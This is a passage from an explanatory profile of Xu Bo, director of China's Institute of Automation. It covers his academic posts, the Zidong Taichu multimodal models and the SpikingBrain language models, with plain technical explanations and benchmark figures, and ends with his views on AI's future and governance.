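The USTC profile lists Xu as head of the automation department at the university, which is in Hefei, several hundred miles from CASIA. USTC belongs to CAS, which has paired the university's departments with its research institutes since USTC was founded in 1958. The institutes supply teachers, take students for research and often provide a nominal head. Xu's post was probably nominal too, with somebody in Hefei handling the daily work, since a full-time institute director could hardly have run a department so far away.

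Chinese press reports have also called him dean of the school of artificial intelligence at UCAS, the academy's other large university, which trains many of the graduate students at CAS institutes. CAS opened the school in 2017 and gave CASIA the main responsibility for running it. This let the institute shape the courses of students who might later work in its laboratories.

The profile also lists him as a vice-president of the Chinese Information Processing Society, the national society for research on handling Chinese by computer. Its subjects include speech, translation and text input, which cover most of what Xu worked on before he became director. He sat on the editorial boards of the society's *Journal of Chinese Information Processing* and of *Acta Automatica Sinica*, a general automation journal that CASIA publishes jointly with the Chinese Association of Automation. Board members'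 duties vary widely, and neither title shows that he chose which papers to publish.

The only date given for these posts is June 2021, and some may date from earlier. The profile's summary of his research ends with work that began in 2005, which suggests that USTC reused an earlier biography and added his new titles at the top. It is therefore safer to say that he had held these posts by 2021 than that he still held all of them then.

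Xu's known society posts are all in China. Zong Chengqing, his former partner in speech translation, became president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international society for research on language and computers, in January 2025. That April, the institute announced that Zong had been elected a foreign member of a European academy of sciences.

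## Which AI programmes has he led, and what does he say about AI's future?

CASIA's two best-known AI programmes under Xu are Zidong Taichu, a family of models for text, images, sound and other data, and SpikingBrain, a set of language models inspired by nerve cells. Xu publicly presented version 2.0 of Zidong Taichu, but another CASIA researcher, Wang Jinqiao, led the team behind the original. Xu and his colleague Guoqi Li jointly supervised SpikingBrain, and other members of the group designed it.

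### Zidong Taichu

CAS began developing multimodal models in 2019 and in 2021 released the first Zidong Taichu, which handled text, images and sound. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026), a profile of Wang by the state news agency Xinhua, credits him and his team with the launch. It also repeats a description of the model as the world's first with 100 billion parameters to combine those three kinds of data, but doesn't name who made the comparison. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because only an earlier model with both that size and that combination of data would disprove it.

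Xu unveiled version 2.0 of the Zidong Taichu model in Shanghai on 16 June 2023. It added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds (sets of points in space like those a laser scanner records), according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023). *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, an account of the launch by Huawei's AI software project MindSpore, describes Xu's demonstrations, in which the model told a story about Beethoven from the *Moonlight Sonata*, found its position in a three-dimensional scene, and interpreted pictures and speech together.

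Xu said the institute added the extra data types because users had asked for them. Factories need to process temperature, humidity, pressure and liquid levels, and hospitals need to combine test results with scans. He said the institute had explored uses in neurosurgery, legal advice, medical diagnosis and checking images of traffic violations. In one project, the model combined sight and touch data for a surgical robot called MicroNeuro. In another, CASIA worked with Peking Union Medical College Hospital on diagnosing rare diseases. The two accounts of the launch don't show how well any of these uses worked, because neither gives an error rate.

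### How one model handles many kinds of data

A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have nothing in common as computer files, so a multimodal model has to convert them into a form it can compare. CASIA hasn't explained Zidong Taichu's method in detail in its announcements, but the usual approach starts with a separate network, called an encoder, for each kind of data. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Engineers train the encoders together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

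A common way to do this is to take a batch of pictures with their captions and to penalise the model whenever a picture's vector is too close to the wrong caption. For picture *i*, the penalty is

loss = −ln [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / τ) / sum over *j* of exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / τ)]

Here *s*ᵢⱼ measures how closely the vectors of picture *i* and caption *j* point in the same direction, and the constant τ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from bad ones. Suppose there are three captions and τ is 0.2. An untrained model might give all three a similarity of 0.2, so the correct caption gets a third of the total and the loss is about 1.10. If training raises the correct caption's similarity to 0.8, its share rises to 91% and the loss falls to about 0.10.

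The encoders' vectors then go into a language model alongside the vectors for words. A question about a photograph becomes one series of vectors, some from the picture and some from the text, and the model processes them together. To produce pictures or sound, it needs another network that converts its output into those forms.

Adding a new kind of data means training another encoder, usually on examples with written descriptions. If point clouds and sounds are both aligned with text, they are also roughly aligned with each other, even if nobody has collected matching pairs. But sensor data is probably much harder to add well than video, because the web has billions of captioned photographs and very few captioned pressure readings.

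### Huawei, Wuhan and Wang Jinqiao

CASIA developed the algorithms for Zidong Taichu. Huawei supplied its Ascend chips and MindSpore software, and a public computing centre in Wuhan provided the computing power. The partnership dates from May 2021, when CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake development zone announced plans for a general AI platform. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the centre opened that month with a capacity of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and had four times as much by September 2024.

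In December 2021 the partners added Wuhan AI Research, an institute that CASIA leads and that planned to employ 200 researchers. Its director, Wang, is also CASIA's deputy chief engineer and chairs a company that sells Zidong Taichu technology. CASIA does the theory, Wuhan AI Research does the engineering, and the company makes products.

Wang is executive deputy director of CASIA's own Zidong Taichu centre. Someone with that title normally runs a centre day to day under a director who is busy elsewhere. Xu could be that director, but this is a guess.

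Version 3.0 was released by 2024. China Daily reported its launch in Wuhan and a technology award at that year's World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises. By June 2026 Wang's team was using the latest version for robots and scientific research. The team had opened a training base in Beijing where staff operate humanoid robots, for example to repair electrical equipment, and had built an AI agent to help scientists. Xinhua's profile doesn't give the latest version's number. It quotes Wang on the team's mission, and he seems to have become the programme's main public representative.

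### SpikingBrain and the cost of attention

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) credits Xu Bo with supervising the project with Li and taking part in the discussion and analysis of the results. Yuqi Pan and Yuhong Chou designed the models, Siyu Ding proposed the spiking units, and Han Xu and Xuerui Qiu developed the ways of coding the spikes.

The project's main target was attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the tokens before it. Every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The program compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then mixes those tokens' values according to how well their keys match the query. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, which is 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The program also has to keep every key and value in memory.

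SpikingBrain-7B, with 7 billion parameters, alternates two cheaper kinds of layer. One is sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 4,000 or so tokens. The other is linear attention, which drops a normalising step from the standard formula. What remains, for token *t*, is

output = sum over *s* ≤ *t* of (query*ₜ* · key*ₛ*) × value*ₛ*

The query is the same in every term, so it can come outside the sum. The program then needs only a running total of keys multiplied by values:

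total*ₜ* = total*ₜ₋₁* + key*ₜ* × value*ₜ*

output = query*ₜ* × total*ₜ*

The total is a table of fixed size, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. The designers also added a gate that lets old information fade. But a fixed table cannot keep every detail of a long text, and Pan, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention is weaker at recalling specific facts.

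The larger model, SpikingBrain-76B, combines linear attention with sliding-window attention in 24 of its 28 layers and with full attention in the other four. Most layers also contain 16 alternative blocks, called experts, plus one that is always on. A small network routes each token to one of the 16, so the model uses only about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters at a time.

The team built both models from Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer by Alibaba, reusing its parameters and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025) reported that the model needed only about 2% of the data that mainstream models use. That figure covers only the conversion of a trained model, and excludes the 18 trillion tokens Qwen2.5 had already learned from. A team starting with nothing would need far more data.

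The training ran for over two weeks without a break on hundreds of C550 chips from MetaX, a Chinese company. It used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 25.8% for the same set-up on Nvidia's A800. This is good evidence that Chinese chips could handle a job of this size, which was one of the project's stated aims.

### How the units spike

Units in an ordinary network pass on numbers such as 0.3 or 3.2. SpikingBrain turns each number into a count of pulses, using a threshold that adjusts to the typical size of the numbers:

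threshold = average size of the numbers / *k*

count = number / threshold, rounded to the nearest whole number

The designers choose *k*, and a larger value gives more pulses and more precision. For example, the made-up numbers 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 3.2 have an average size of 1.0, ignoring the minus sign, so if *k* is 2 the threshold is 0.5. The counts are 0, −1, 1 and 6. The first unit sends no pulse and the second sends a negative one. The last could send six pulses, but because six is 110 in binary, it can send just two, worth 4 and 2.

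A suitable chip could save energy by skipping the silent units and by replacing multiplication with addition, because a pulse is always 1, 0 or −1. Such chips, called neuromorphic chips, exist on a small scale. CASIA scientists and Swiss partners developed one called Speck that uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest. Ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) gain little from the pulses, so on them SpikingBrain works with the whole counts in one step.

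These units are much simpler than nerve cells, and simpler even than the standard simplified model of one, which builds up charge over time and gradually leaks it. The team removed the leak and merged the time steps during training, because both made large models hard to train. The result is close to quantisation, the common practice of rounding a model's numbers so that it needs fewer computing resources.

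### Speed, accuracy and energy

SpikingBrain-7B began answering a million-token input 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5-7B. The "over 100 times" figure for 4 million tokens is an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen2.5 on inputs that long. At 128,000 tokens on a MetaX chip, SpikingBrain-7B began 1.4 to 2.8 times sooner, depending on the software. On an ordinary desktop processor, a 1-billion-parameter version generated text 15 times faster than a comparable Llama model at 256,000 tokens.

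All these gains come from the more efficient attention and would occur without spiking. Xinhua's report wrongly links the 26.5-fold gain to spiking neurons. It also describes the model as trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, but the team measured that gain on Nvidia H100s.

The accuracy tests compared SpikingBrain-7B with ordinary transformers of about the same size. Scores are out of 100:

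| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 65.8 | 65.7 | 62.6 | 74.2 |
| General knowledge, Chinese (CMMLU) | 71.6 | 52.4 | 44.6 | 81.7 |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 69.8 | 51.5 | 47.0 | 81.6 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 43.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 70.9 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 72.8 |

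SpikingBrain's lead over Llama and Mistral in Chinese isn't very meaningful, because those models were trained on little Chinese text. Qwen2.5 is a better comparison, since SpikingBrain began as a copy of it. The conversion lowered scores by about 8 points on English general knowledge and 10 to 12 on the Chinese tests. SpikingBrain-76B came much closer, but still scored below the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on all five tests.

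These scores are for the models with spiking switched off. Turning it on and rounding the parameters to 8 bits lowered the average on another set of tests from 70.0 to 68.8 for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 71.3 for the larger. The loss is small, but the changes bring no comparable benefit on today's GPUs.

The benefit would be lower energy use on future chips. Pan, Feng and colleagues estimate that a standard 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an 8-bit one 0.23, and their spiking version 0.034, or 97.7% less than the standard one. Moving to 8-bit numbers, which ordinary models can also do, cuts energy use by a factor of 6.5. Spiking cuts it by a further factor of 6.8, on what the team admits are idealised assumptions about the hardware.

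### SpikingBrain2.0

The follow-up came in April 2026, with Pan again as first author and Xu and Li as corresponding authors. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one for text and one for text and images, into models with 5 billion parameters. Converting the text model took only 14 billion tokens of continued training, and the two conversions together took under 7,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. The converted text model kept over 95% of the original's average score on general tests.

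Its new attention addresses the first version's weak recall. In about three-quarters of the attention layers, the running total has several compartments, and each token updates only the most relevant ones. The remaining layers keep all the earlier keys and values, divide them into blocks and apply exact attention to the blocks that best match the query. At 4 million tokens, the model starts answering about ten times sooner than the original Qwen3.

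Pan, Zhuang and colleagues also simulated a chip for the spiking version. It used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an 8-bit design without spikes, depending on clock speed. The 2025 estimate of an 85% saving covered only the arithmetic. The simulation is the more realistic guide, and it suggests that spiking might halve power use.

### What Xu says about AI's future

At the Zidong Taichu launch in June 2023, Xu argued that people learn and interact through several senses, and that AI needs multimodal abilities to reach a higher level of intelligence. He also said he wanted to bring companies, universities and researchers together to turn general AI into an industry.

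His fullest known statement is *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, an article published on 3 November 2023 with Poo Muming, the head of CEBSIT. Xu and Poo (2023) called large language models a feasible approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and wrote that nobody had yet found an upper limit to what the models could do. They expected further progress from combining the models with robots that learn by acting in the world.

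Their main technical worry was energy. A model is trained once, but each use adds to the cost. They cited estimates of $1.7 million to train ChatGPT and 0.177 cents to process 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the total cost of use would exceed the cost of training after about 960 billion tokens. The human brain does harder tasks on about 20 watts.

Xu and Poo proposed three ways to copy the brain. Networks could have more varied units and more selective connections, instead of just more of both. New learning rules could improve or replace backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Spiking networks could run on neuromorphic chips.

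SpikingBrain carries out only part of this plan. It uses a simplified form of spiking, but the team trained it with ordinary backpropagation and took most of its parameters from a transformer. In Xinhua's September 2025 report on the launch, Xu said the model opened "a non-Transformer technical path for the new generation of AI development". That describes the 7B model's attention fairly, but it fits the 76B model less well, because four of that model's layers still use full attention. Other laboratories had already built models that mixed linear and standard attention, so the path was not new. Xu was more cautious about hardware, saying only that SpikingBrain might inspire chips that use less power.

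Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University (2025) argue in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that China is pursuing several routes to general AI at once, including brain-inspired systems and robots, while American companies have bet mostly on language models. They cite Xu's views as evidence, naming him among the leading scientists who doubt that language models alone can produce general AI. They rely on the 2023 article for his views, and also list a paper he co-wrote that year on a brain-inspired way to stop neural networks losing old skills as they learn new ones.

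This makes Xu sound more sceptical than he was. The article says that language models lack much of the brain's complexity, but it presents brain research mainly as a way to make the models cheaper and more flexible. Others in the Georgetown report go much further. Zhu Songchun, who runs a rival institute in Beijing, says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI. Zeng Yi, Xu's colleague at CASIA, believes that only AI modelled on the brain's structure and evolution can be truly meaningful and beneficial to humans. Xu is not known to have endorsed either position. His institute has built both conventional large models and brain-inspired ones, which fits the broader claim about several routes better than his own words do.

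Xu has said little about safety in the statements available in English, though he may have said more in Chinese. In the last paragraph of the 2023 article, he and Poo feared that a few profit-driven corporations, or individuals with uncertain motives, would control large language models. They warned that this could be "no less dangerous than the unregulated use of nuclear power or biotechnology". They called for governments and industries to agree on global governance of AGI, which they described as necessary for the survival of humanity.

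Despite its strong language, the article proposes no treaty, regulator or limit on development. It treats the danger as a matter of who controls AI, and does not discuss whether an advanced system might escape control. The SpikingBrain report, which Xu co-signed, warns that cheaper models could spread harmful or biased content more widely, and asks users to add their own safeguards and filters.
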